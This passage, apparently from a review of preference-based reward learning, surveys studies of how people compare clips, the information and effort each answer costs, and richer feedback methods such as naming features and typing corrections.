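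Training also takes time. Judging by the payments, trained participants needed about half an hour and the others about fifteen minutes. At the 2017 contractors' pace, the extra fifteen minutes would have produced another 180 to 300 answers. These results come only from people who passed checks on attention and understanding, which excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the one with reworded questions. A random user would therefore probably be harder to influence, or at least less predictable.

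Training people may be worth the cost for a company that pays them to judge clips all day. For someone teaching their own robot, it makes more sense to adapt the program, since people seem to lean towards regret even without training. Asking a clearer question takes no extra work, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking more than one kind of question. The program can learn more from two kinds of answer than from either alone. Someone who judges outcomes can tell it that winning a lottery is better than losing, and someone who judges decisions can tell it that buying the ticket was a mistake.

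### What people think the agent can do

Regret measures a clip against perfect behaviour, including perfect behaviour after the clip ends. People may instead expect the agent to make mistakes. Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one that sometimes swerves, so which road a person should prefer depends on how well the car is driven.

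Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take this into account in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Participants judged 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car was faster and the other more cautious. Before judging, one group watched a video of the car obeying the rules and overtaking safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

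People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study therefore shows that two opposite impressions can lead people to answer differently, but not what people assume when nobody has given them an impression.

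Which belief would be best? Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge by what the agent will be capable of after training. They tried this with a simulated teacher on a small grid that had a goal worth 200 points and two cliff cells costing 200 each. The agent made a random move some of the time, and the teacher held a correct or incorrect belief about how often:

| Teacher's belief about random moves | Agent never moves at random | Agent moves at random 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
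|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The numbers are the trained agent's average total reward. The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the other column, where the agent slipped 10% of the time, the agent did better with a teacher who thought it never slipped. A teacher's overconfidence in the agent generally did more harm the clumsier the agent was, because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs.

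Nobody knows in advance how good a home user's robot will become. Early in training, a standard program shows the user clips of a clumsy robot, which may lead them to reward caution that a competent robot won't need. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour from time to time. Showing the latest behaviour would keep people's beliefs up to date, but the behaviour the agent hasn't learned yet matters most.

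### The shape of people's mistakes

Partial return and regret are both ways of scoring a clip. The standard method also assumes that people sometimes choose the lower-scoring clip, and that the odds of choosing the better one grow exponentially with its lead in score. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object to this model of mistakes, which is named after the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

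Lindner and El-Assady argue, without new data, that feedback is personal, because novices and experts can reliably judge different things. It is also contextual, since a doctor may evaluate a medical system more carefully than the average person evaluates a phone assistant, and dynamic, because people learn, tire and lose interest during a session. A single exponential curve for everybody at all times allows for none of this. They also criticise *B-Pref*, whose simulated teachers make human-like mistakes, because those mistakes are based on neither research on cognitive biases nor human data.

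They concede that researchers use simple models because these make learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make learning harder. That is a serious drawback when a user gives only a few hundred answers, because a program that also has to estimate each person's reliability, and how it changes over an evening, has less information left for working out what the person wants.

Experiments have since found some of what they described. The driving study and the reworded questions show that context changes answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked their results without the exponential curve. The percentages in their table come from a simple rule, which predicts that people always choose the clip with the higher score or lower regret, so regret's lead over partial return doesn't depend on any assumption about the shape of errors.

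This check doesn't test the curve itself. To do that, researchers would need many answers to the same question, to see whether mistakes become rarer at an exponential rate as the lead grows. In the training and rewording experiments, no two people in a group judged the same pairs, apart from one final attention check. Metcalf and colleagues collected more suitable data by having 50 people judge every pair. If the true curve is different, the program may still rank the clips correctly but wrongly estimate how much better one is than another, and therefore which risks are worth taking.

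### Users who have no preference yet

The researchers gave everyone in the van experiments an objective, but real users may not have one. Someone buying their first hiking boots can name a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which determines what ground the boots can handle. Asking this person about lug depth won't reveal a preference, because they haven't formed one.

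*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) introduces a model of such people called COPREF, short for "co-constructed preferences". The modeled user starts with preferences about only a few features and adds others during the conversation. The paper borrows three kinds of feature from economics, which differ in what users need before they can add a preference. Users can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They have to see examples before they know what they like about an *experience feature*. They need an explanation for a *credence feature*, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell.

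To check this against real people, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference straight away, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated all ten preferences unaided. Eleven people asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, and the other 14 asked for only one kind of help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that drew the same type of response from everyone.

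The study asked about sweaters, an everyday product, and 28% of participants described themselves as very familiar with them. But the test counted people as needing help if they made even one request out of ten, and asking for examples took so little effort that some may have done it out of curiosity. The study also counted any written answer as a preference. It didn't check whether people would give the same answer a week later or choose a sweater that matched it.

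### What happens when an assistant expects an expert

The same researchers built a test called COSHOP, in which a language model helps a simulated user find a piece of clothing, a film or a book. Each user has a target item, taken from a real customer's purchases or ratings, but can describe only part of it at first. The model gets up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. The user then picks one based only on the features they have learned to care about. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target.

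Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with COPREF users. Most of this drop could simply be due to starting with less information. A more informative comparison uses users who also give little information at the start but can answer any question about what they want. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with those users and 27.7% of the time with COPREF users. By this measure, the need for examples and explanations cut its success rate by about half.

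The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but typically explained nothing, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. They described their examples poorly, often repeating features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said clearly.

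More capable models have since appeared, so the percentages are already dated. But greater capability alone might not solve the problem, since the small GPT-4.1-mini had the best average of the five models tested. It spent more time talking and less time searching than the others.

The exact size of the fall also depends on how the researchers built their simulated users. They sorted features automatically by comparing a customer's past purchases with the whole catalogue, which produced some strange results. For all 100 simulated readers, the author's name counted as a credence feature, meaning they could form no preference about it until the assistant gave a technical explanation. Real readers form preferences about authors without help. COSHOP is therefore better evidence that the assistants neglect to explain things than of how often real shoppers would buy the wrong item.

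### What a forced choice records

Saracay and colleagues studied conversations, but the same problem affects comparisons. If the person buying boots has to choose between two pairs that differ only in lug depth, they may pick at random. Over many such questions, each option wins about half the time, and the program assigns lug depth no value for this user. It would do the same for an experienced hiker who understood treads and didn't care about lug depth.

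With few answers, the program may infer a preference the user never held. If a user answers ten questions by tossing a coin, there is a 34% chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 7–3 split into a gap of 0.85 points between the two options.

More often, people will choose by something they do understand. If our buyer likes brown, and the brown boots in these pairs mostly have shallow treads, the program may attribute some of the buyer's choices to the shallow treads. It might then recommend shallow treads for a muddy hillside. Showing boots with every combination of colour and tread depth would separate the two, but tread depth would then look unimportant again.

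Allowing a tie doesn't help much, because the program takes it to mean that the options are equally good. "Can't tell" is more honest, but the program discards it, even though it's the one answer that could have prompted an explanation. People may not use the button much. In the first training experiment with the van, the control group chose it for 27 of 500 pairs, and people trained on partial return chose it for only 3. But those people knew what they were supposed to want, so the figures are weak evidence about users who don't.

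Comparisons do have one advantage over plain questions here, because each pair of clips also shows the user two examples. An owner who has never wondered whether a robot should scrape the plates before stacking them may form a firm opinion after seeing it done both ways. Comparing clips can therefore create preferences about experience features as well as record them. But a single reward function then has to fit the answers the owner gave both before and after forming the preference.

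## What is it like to teach an agent by comparing clips?

Most of the studies so far measured what the agent learned from people's answers. In a smaller group, researchers asked people what the teaching was like. These studies cover comparisons and similar methods, such as ranking three behaviours or answering a robot's yes-or-no questions. Four complaints recur across them.

People comparing clips have to answer too many questions, because each answer gives the program very little information. They also see pairs that look alike, or clips that make no sense, because the program picks clips that help it learn. They can't explain why they prefer a clip, because the program records only left, right or a tie. They also can't see what an answer changed, because it goes into a reward model they never look at, and the next pair may be about something else.

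### Why there are so many questions

An answer gives at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the number of possible objectives. If the owner of the table-clearing robot could have any of 1,000 objectives in mind, the first answer leaves at best 500, the second leaves 250, and the ninth leaves about two. Telling 1,000 objectives apart therefore takes at least ten answers.

Mistakes raise the number. If a random 5% of answers are wrong, an answer carries at most

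1 + 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits

Singling out one objective in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and 9.97 / 0.71 comes to about 14 answers.

A thousand possible objectives is a small number. If the owner cares about twelve things, such as speed, noise and chipped plates, and each has one of ten levels of importance, there are 10¹² possible objectives. Telling those apart takes at least 40 answers, or 56 if 5% are wrong. The reward model in the standard method is a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights, and its designers don't specify in advance which things matter. Training doesn't have to get every weight right, since many settings lead to the same behaviour, but the answers still have to rule out far more possibilities than in the twelve-item example.

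These are best-case figures, because they assume that every question splits the remaining objectives evenly. If the program can already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the answer carries less than half a bit. If the clips look the same to the person, who then picks at random, it carries nothing. Researchers who want to choose questions well therefore often look for the largest *information gain*:

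information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the objective

Suppose two objectives are equally likely, and the person would choose clip A 95% of the time under one and 5% of the time under the other. The program's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, but it would be only 0.29 bits if the program knew the objective, so the question yields an average of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of information about the objective. If the person would choose at random under either objective, the question yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits. PEBBLE's default rule uses only the first term, so it would rate these two questions equally.

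According to Bıyık, choosing questions by information gain made learning about ten times as data-efficient as the methods available when his group introduced the approach. It also gave them a rule for when to stop asking.

At the pace of the 2017 contractors, fourteen comparisons would take about a minute, and the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected for each simulated robot would take 35 to 58 minutes.

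### How much effort is one comparison?

Researchers often measure the effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Many studies average the six ratings into one workload score, where lower is better, but they use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly.

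Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of teaching. They divided them up by how much a person has to look at, how much the person has to supply, whether the person can respond to part of what is shown, and how many responses are possible. They then tried a simple version of each with 144 online workers, half of whom taught the landing of a simulated spacecraft and half the captioning of photos:

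| Kind of teaching | Spacecraft | Photos | Order of preference (spacecraft, photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly it with the keyboard | Type a caption | 1st, 3rd |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down for one landing | Thumbs up or down for one caption | 3rd, 1st |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two landings | Pick the better of two captions | 2nd, 2nd |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of one landing | Mark the part of the photo that best supports the caption | 4th, 4th |

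On the spacecraft task, people said comparing clips took more mental effort than giving a thumbs up or down. Comparing also took them longer than flying the craft themselves or giving a thumbs up or down, and they felt less sure of their answers. Marking the best part of a landing was worse still, and was the only method that stood out as frustrating or hard to use. People ranked comparing clips second on both tasks.

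A comparison isn't necessarily easier than a demonstration just because the person does less, although people often assume so. Flying the spacecraft had by far the most possible responses, but people found it easy, perhaps because they never considered most of them. The craft had only four controls, though, so the result might not hold for a robot arm with seven joints.

Koppol and colleagues also timed how quickly people noticed a circle turning pink while they worked, on the theory that people react more slowly when their minds are busy. The timings didn't match the ratings. On the photo task, people reacted fastest during the kind of teaching they rated the most effortful. The researchers suspect that people spent longer on that kind of teaching and so had more chances to watch the circle.

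Each person answered only five questions of each kind, and no agent learned from the answers, since the researchers had made the landings by hand. The study therefore measures how demanding a single comparison is, but not how people feel after several hundred or when the agent doesn't seem to improve.

### Ten people with paralysis

Long sessions are hardest on people who tire easily. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis and limited use of their arms, from causes such as a stroke or spinal cord injury. They averaged 48 out of 91 on a standard scale of independence in movement and 34 out of 35 on the matching scale for thinking and communication.

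The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching things in a kitchen. They had to choose how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay. Each person did this in three ways, in varying order. In a questionnaire, they picked a level for each setting in seven situations, which took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Saying or typing whatever they thought of the robot took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third way was to compare pairs of settings. Finishing would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, when people had done about 41.

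That is 44 seconds per comparison, roughly nine to fifteen times as long as the 2017 contractors took. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

The number 153 is a poor guide to how many comparisons the standard method needs, because the study covered every pair. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten options to 190 for twenty. Shankar and colleagues wanted every pair because they used label ranking, which treats each comparison separately and can therefore represent circular preferences. The standard method gives each clip a score, which can be used to predict the likely result for pairs that nobody has judged. If a user prefers slow to medium and medium to fast, they don't need to compare slow with fast.

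The researchers argue that these users would face too many comparisons even if the pairs were well chosen, but they didn't test this. A program that picks better pairs asks fewer questions, but it is less likely to shorten the 44 seconds, because the person still has to watch two videos for each question.

People rated free speech as less burdensome than comparisons on all six NASA-TLX scales. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no statistical test for it. People also rated speech better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance, though it took two minutes longer. They rated it slightly worse on effort and frustration, mainly because of one person who was already exhausted when they came to it straight from the comparisons.

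### From a spoken complaint to a setting

The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. To turn them into settings, the system first has a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) sort them by the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard, to find the need behind each remark. Someone who says the robot is too fast may have trouble moving out of its way, or may just find it frightening.

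The model goes through the task one phase at a time and writes a default for each setting, with exceptions and reasons. For example, it might have the robot keep a medium distance by default but a large one when approaching the user's weaker side. It then rewrites these rules as trees of yes-or-no questions, which the robot can follow without interpreting anything. The system repeats this process ten times, a second model (GPT-5.1) scores the trees for logical faults, and the system keeps the best set. If none of the ten sets is free of faults, the system stops and requests human review.

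Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the finished trees and found each one correctly represented. The participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them. But no one finished the comparisons, so nobody knows whether they would have led to better or worse settings. The robot also never acted on any of the trees. The study is good evidence that these users found talking easier than comparing, but it doesn't show that they taught the robot more by talking.

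The task also suited the two quicker methods. A designer had already reduced the robot's behaviour to three settings with a few levels each, so a short questionnaire could cover them all. Comparing clips is meant for tasks where nobody has defined such settings.

### Comparing clips or moving the robot's arm

Comparing clips seems much less physically demanding than another common way of teaching a robot, guiding its arm through the task by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), twelve people chose between simulated videos of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee and rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. In an earlier study by the same group, twelve other people guided an arm by hand and rated the physical demand at 31.7.

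The difference is large and statistically significant, but it comes from two separate studies with different participants and is confined to physical effort. Average workload over all six scales was 17.4 for comparing clips and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.205). Without the physical scale, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7.

Moreover, the 17.4 comes only from rounds in which the robot explained what it wanted to know. In rounds without explanations, which are closer to the standard method, the workload averaged about 25, no lower than for guiding the arm. So comparisons spare people the physical effort of moving the arm, but these figures give little reason to think that they reduce mental effort.

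In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people judged a simulated robot's behaviour with two tools, for 21 minutes each. One tool showed ordinary pairs, while the other let users explore the behaviours and compare whole groups. The groupwise tool was designed to collect more useful feedback, but people rated the pairs as easier to use. All ten had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, so they should have been better able than most people to handle the more complicated tool.

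### Do better questions make it easier?

When the program chooses better questions, the person has fewer to answer. Whether each question is also easier to answer depends on what the program shows and tells them.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions by planning routes for different guesses about what the user wants. The program keeps a range of possible objectives, each a set of weights on things like the length of a route and the ground it crosses. It picks a few that differ a lot and plans the best route for each. For a delivery robot, one route might be best for a user who wants speed and another for a user who wants the robot to stay off asphalt. The program then shows the user the pair of routes with the largest information gain.

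The program can also change the surroundings. If no route through the robot's usual streets separates two objectives, the program turns some grass into gravel on the map and plans again. For a robot that carries coffee across a table, it rearranges the objects on the table.

Twenty-five people tried CRED and two other methods on both tasks, with six questions per task for each method. One alternative showed random routes in random surroundings. The other was modelled on the 2017 method and showed what the robot would do under its current best guess, with some random variation. The figures are medians:

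| | CRED | Random routes | Modelled on the 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table: match with the true reward (1 is perfect) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Streets: match with the true reward | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's questions taught the robot more and felt easier. Random routes were the hardest to judge, and Tung and colleagues say people had trouble interpreting them. Each route in CRED is the best one for some set of preferences, so the person can see what the robot is trying to do.

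The table task had only four weights. The largest was for keeping the coffee away from electronics, which the researchers had told participants to do. It was twice the weight for path length and twenty times that of the other two. The program could do well by finding out what mattered most, without measuring anything precisely. This helps explain how it reached a match of 0.97 with only six answers, which can distinguish at most 64 objectives.

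The baseline was also weaker than the original 2017 method in some ways. It used CRED's weighted sum instead of a neural network, and its questions could come only from a single fixed environment. With only six questions, there was little chance to benefit from showing the person new behaviour as the robot improved.

### Telling people what the question is about

Merker and colleagues start from a robot that has already learned something from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but ignore how close it comes to people. The robot then draws the wrong conclusion about how close it should come to people. If it chooses comparisons based on that conclusion, it wastes the first few on undoing the mistake.

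Their program sorts the things that might matter into three groups. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about people, and assumes that an apple on the table has a weight near zero. Its remaining uncertainty is all about people, so the question with the largest information gain is about them. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

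Before the questions, the program can also display which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the human, and a request that the person focus on it. It then treats the answers as being about that feature alone.

The twelve participants tried all four combinations of ordinary or targeted questions, with and without an explanation. After ten answers, targeted questions and explanations each led to a better reward function, by about the same amount, and the two together did best. Explanations also reduced average workload, from 24.7 to 17.6 with ordinary questions and from 25.1 to 17.2 with targeted ones, while targeting made little difference to it. Participants also said that the explained questions were easier to answer and that they better understood what the robot was trying to learn.

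In the coffee study, choosing better questions helped the robot but didn't make answering feel easier. Explaining the questions helped the person as well. Better questions did feel easier in CRED, probably because it replaced clips that people had trouble understanding, whereas both kinds of question in the coffee study showed an arm carrying a mug in much the same way.

When participants ranked the four combinations, they showed no significant preference for the ones with explanations. One said that knowing what the robot was unclear about made teaching easier, but another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named item over everything else, and a third liked doing the balancing. Simulations supported the concern about priority. When the demonstrations had neglected only one thing, learning with explanations improved at first and then got worse, because the answers showed how the user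 felt about that thing but not how much it should count against the rest.

The study also gave the program help it wouldn't have in a home. The researchers generated the flawed demonstrations themselves and told the program what had been neglected. With real demonstrations, the program would sometimes explain the wrong thing.

### Clips that look alike and robots that don't seem to learn

*Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues more broadly that a robot that picks questions only for what it will learn can make the teacher's job harder, and the teacher may then answer more slowly or make more mistakes. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe one way this happens.

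Suppose a user gives gentleness a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.6, and the robot has nearly worked this out. A movement with a gentleness of 0.8 and a speed of 0.6 scores 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Showing it next to a worse movement would teach the robot little, because the robot can already predict the user's choice. It learns more from two movements it can't rank, such as a quick, rough one (gentleness −0.6, speed 0.8) and a slow, gentle one (0.6 and −0.8), which both score 0. The user therefore keeps seeing mediocre movements, even though the robot has learned what a good one looks like.

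A program can avoid this by searching near the user's current favourites. CMA-ES, a general search method, draws new behaviours at random around a central point and moves that point towards the ones the user ranks highest. The behaviour visibly improves, but the options are so close together that they are hard to tell apart. Dennler and colleagues combined the two ideas in a program that draws many behaviours around the central point, groups them into clusters, and shows the user the behaviour in the middle of each cluster.

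Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm how to hand over an object and a small tabletop robot how to look happy, sad or angry. They ranked three behaviours at a time and rated each method afterwards:

| | Most informative | Near the favourites | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Average place (2 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

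The combined method did significantly better than both others on adaptation and in the final ranking, but it was significantly easier to use than only one of them, the method that showed look-alike behaviours. People liked the method that asked the most informative questions least. In earlier simulations of four robot tasks, that method had given the most accurate picture of the user's preferences, although the differences were mostly small.

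Participants could press a button at any time to see the robot's current estimate of the best behavior. They still rated the method with the most informative questions lowest for adaptation, so a button that shows progress may not be enough if the questions don't show it too. The study had only fourteen participants, all students, so this evidence is weak.

The standard method partly avoids the problem, because its clips come from the agent's own practice and improve as the agent does. But better clips tend to look more alike, and the people in Metcalf and colleagues' study seemed to struggle to compare similar clips.

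Some researchers push people to choose even when the clips look alike. The groupwise study, like the 2017 one, gave people a second criterion for near-ties. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* had a key for ties, but the researchers asked them to avoid it and go by the displayed scores when in doubt. This produces a firm answer to every question but loses ties that might have been useful.

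### When the robot asks all the questions

In the standard method, the program decides what to ask and when to stop, and the person only answers. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) tested how people feel about having different amounts of control. In the experiment, 24 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of coloured paper, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle on top of a square. The teacher laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested the robot by asking it.

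In one session Simon asked no questions. In another he asked for a particular example after each one the teacher gave. In a third he asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being useful, and in a fourth only when the teacher invited questions. Without questions, 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. Simon learned significantly better with all three kinds of questioning, with no significant difference between them.

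In their comments, people described constant questions as the easiest way to teach, and one person liked not having to think. But they felt they had less control than in any other session, and some disliked being bombarded or playing a minor part. Of the two compromises, two thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves, and the rest preferred to let Simon decide when to ask because it was less work.

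The questions also left people unsure of when they had finished. People underestimated what Simon knew and kept teaching after it had learned everything, so the questions didn't save a significant amount of time. These teachers could test the robot whenever they wanted. Someone comparing clips usually can't, and has to judge the agent's progress from the clips that come next.

*Power to the People*, a review by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) of how people teach learning systems, discusses these findings under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles". It describes the constant questions as annoying and reports that some people lost track of what they were teaching. This is harsher than the original paper, in which people enjoyed even the session with constant questions more than the one with none. Simon's questions also differed from comparisons because he asked for one labelled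 example at a time and the teacher was free to ignore him.

The review has more direct evidence that people want to tell an agent things that the system gives them no way to express. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, people taught a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing it, and could attach a reward to a particular object. The researchers said that people couldn't tell the agent what to do next, but some tried to anyway by rewarding an empty bowl that they wanted it to pick up. In another experiment, people teaching a simulated drone could choose between demonstrations, examples and feedback on its behaviour. Nobody used feedback alone, and most used it only after teaching the drone in another way.

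## Do users teach better when they can say more than which clip is better?

Researchers have tried five kinds of feedback meant to give an agent more information than a plain comparison does. Users can name the features that mattered, describe how a clip should change, ask for more or less of some quality, compare whole groups of clips, or rate one clip at a time. Most of these require more work from the people who build the system, and some require more from the user.

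### Naming what mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024), people taught a program which mushrooms to pick. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each, and its score is a weighted sum of the six. In a plain comparison, users say only which of two mushrooms is better. In the richer version, they also say which has the better colour, the better shape and so on, and describe which features decided their choice.

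The answers about single features go through the same Bradley-Terry formula as the answers about whole mushrooms, and the program combines the two losses:

loss = (1 − w) · (loss on whole mushrooms) + w · (loss on single features)

A weight w of 0.5 worked best.

The program uses the description to make up new comparisons. It assumes that a feature the user didn't mention didn't matter, so the user would have chosen the same way if the two mushrooms had swapped their values for it. Suppose a user prefers a green, heavy mushroom to a red, light one and gives colour as the reason. The program adds a second pair with the weights swapped, and records that green and light beats red and heavy. If all scores start at zero, the two answers push them like this:

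| Comparison | Green | Red | Heavy | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and heavy beats red and light | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green and light beats red and heavy (made up) | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the made-up pair, the program would have credited the weight as much as the colour. A user who names two of the six features leaves four to swap, so one answer yields up to 2⁴ − 1 = 15 new pairs.

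But people also leave out features that mattered only a little. Suppose the green mushroom is 2 points better on colour and 1 point better on each of four other features, and the user mentions only colour because it mattered most. Once the program swaps the other four, the green mushroom is 2 points worse overall, yet the program still records it as the winner. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so they don't assume that weight never matters. In their simulations, the method helped most when few features affected the score.

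They then tested it on 36 online workers, 12 in each of three groups, who answered 30 questions each. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared every feature, and the third did both and also described the important features. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward functions, measured by the probability each function assigned to the best mushroom. Again, the lead was largest when few features mattered.

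The effort scores are harder to interpret. People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.02), and they were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). People who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions didn't differ significantly from the mushroom-only group on any of these measures (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. But the people who wrote descriptions had to give that feedback too, so they did more work than those who only compared features. With 12 people in each group, the difference between these two groups may be due to chance. The paper gives no average scores, so we can't tell how large any of the differences were.

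The participants also weren't teaching their own tastes. The researchers gave them reward functions and trained them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness, so they knew exactly which features counted, whereas real descriptions are messier. In a second task, booking flights, Peng and colleagues used descriptions that people had typed for an earlier study, and GPT-4 turned each one into a list of relevant features. The method still learned faster than one using only comparisons, although these people were also describing preferences that researchers had assigned to them.

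### Describing how a clip should change

With *comparative language*, the user watches one clip and types a correction such as "move slower" or "move farther from the stove". Shankar and colleagues turned free-form speech into fixed rules for a robot. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) instead used each correction to train a reward model.

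The program first has to learn what such sentences mean for a robot's movements. It trains on pairs of recorded movements, A and B, each with a sentence on how B differs from A. One network turns each movement into a list of numbers φ, and a language model called T5 turns the sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Both train on

loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

which is small when ψ points in the same direction as the change from A to B. "Move faster" thus becomes a direction that leads from slow movements to fast ones. Nobody's preferences are involved yet, since the sentence is correct whether or not anyone wants a faster robot.

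When a user then types "move farther from the stove" about a movement, the program adds the list that represents the sentence, ψ, to the list that represents the movement, φ. The sum, φ + ψ, represents an imaginary movement like the first but farther from the stove. The program treats the sentence as a comparison in which the user preferred the imaginary movement to the original, and fits the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

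The program also learns from what the user could have typed but didn't. It generates imaginary movements from other sentences, such as "move faster", and records that the user preferred their own correction to those too. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of speed and distance from the stove, and every sentence changes one of them by the same amount. The comparison with the original movement shows that the weight on distance is above zero. The comparison with the faster movement shows that it is also larger than the weight on speed, so the program learns from the same sentence which of the two matters more to the user.

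Ten people used the method to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each answered 20 questions by typing corrections and 20 by comparing two movements, and half started with the comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the movement that the reward model currently scored highest.

They rated these movements significantly higher when they had taught with language (p < 0.05). Language also scored 23.9% higher on average in a survey about the teaching itself, which covered things like how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it. Nine of the ten found language time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than language (six).

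On average, people took 11.3% less time to give a typed answer than to make a comparison, because they had to watch only one movement. This saving might disappear with the standard method, whose clips last a second or two, since watching another clip takes less time than typing a sentence.

The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants rated their experience of machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average, and that seven of the ten had interacted with a robot before. It adds a study with ten new people, in which the program chose movements by information gain instead of at random. Their survey scores were 8.31% higher with movements chosen by information gain, but their ratings of the robot's behaviour didn't improve significantly.

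The task was also small. The program only had to pick the best of 32 recorded movements, which five bits are enough to identify, and the robot didn't learn a new policy. The engineers had prepared sentences about only three qualities: speed, distance from the pan and success at getting the spoon. A user who wanted a quieter robot could have typed "move more quietly", but the program would have had no direction for it. Hirota and colleagues add that people naturally give vaguer instructions, such as telling a robot to be careful around a stove, which the program can't yet connect to a particular quality.

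### Asking for more or less of a quality

The owner of a household robot may want it to walk more softly and take smaller steps while people are asleep. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, let users ask for this directly. The user watches the robot, picks a quality such as softness or step size, and asks for more or less of it without having to give a number. The robot adjusts, and the user keeps asking for changes until they are satisfied.

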